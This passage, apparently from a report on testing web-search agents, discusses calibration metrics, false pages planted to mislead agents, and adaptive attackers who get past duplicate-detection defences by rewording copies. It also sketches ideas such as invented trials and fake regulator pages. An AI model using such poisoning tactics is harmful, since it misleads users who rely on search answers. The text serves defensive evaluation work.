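- Calibration, in SeekBench's sense, is whether the agent answers when it has good evidence and only then. The untrained model answered without ever finding good evidence in 63.1% of searches, and the trained agents in 35.3%.

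The last result can be reconciled with Yang and colleagues' finding that the usual training nearly stops agents from declining to answer, because the two studies measured different things. A trained agent that searches better will less often have to answer without good evidence, but it can still be unwilling to decline when the evidence doesn't exist.

SeekBench also counts evidence as good if it is clear and sufficient to answer the question, and a well-written false page can be both. An agent could therefore score well while accepting everything it reads. A designer could adapt the method by labelling each page true or false, which is easy in a test where the designer planted the false ones.

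### Calibration and attackers who adapt

A threshold of 80% protects users only if the agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses four, an agent that is right only 60% of the time loses one point per answer on average (0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1), and the user would be better off without it.

The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. This average can hide large errors in the answers users see. Suppose an agent gives 300 answers at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right, and 100 at 90%, of which 70 are right. The calibration error is only 5 percentage points, because the larger group is perfectly calibrated. But with an 80% threshold, users would see only the smaller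 group, whose answers lose half a point each on average. Testers should therefore report calibration separately for answers above the threshold. They should also separate questions with planted pages from those without, because Shah and Ozgur's agents stayed highly confident when a planted article had misled them.

Finally, the attackers in a test should know how the defence works and have time to find ways around it. Two of the defences in the EchoSpec table look for copies that share wording or structure, and neither protected the agent from copies that a model had freely reworded. Both might have looked effective if the testers had used a fixed template for the copies. In the supplement case, an adaptive attacker might give each of the five articles its own invented trial, add a fake regulator's page, or first build a record of accuracy on other supplements.

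An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, 100 independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time, so a test with no successes in 100 attempts only rules out success rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1%. They learn much less from 100 versions of one attack than from 100 different attacks.

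A 3% success rate also understates the risk, because attackers can practise in private. Someone who tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 3% chance of working, has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Testers should let their own attackers practise too, and report both the average success rate across all wordings and how often the best wording succeeds on new questions.
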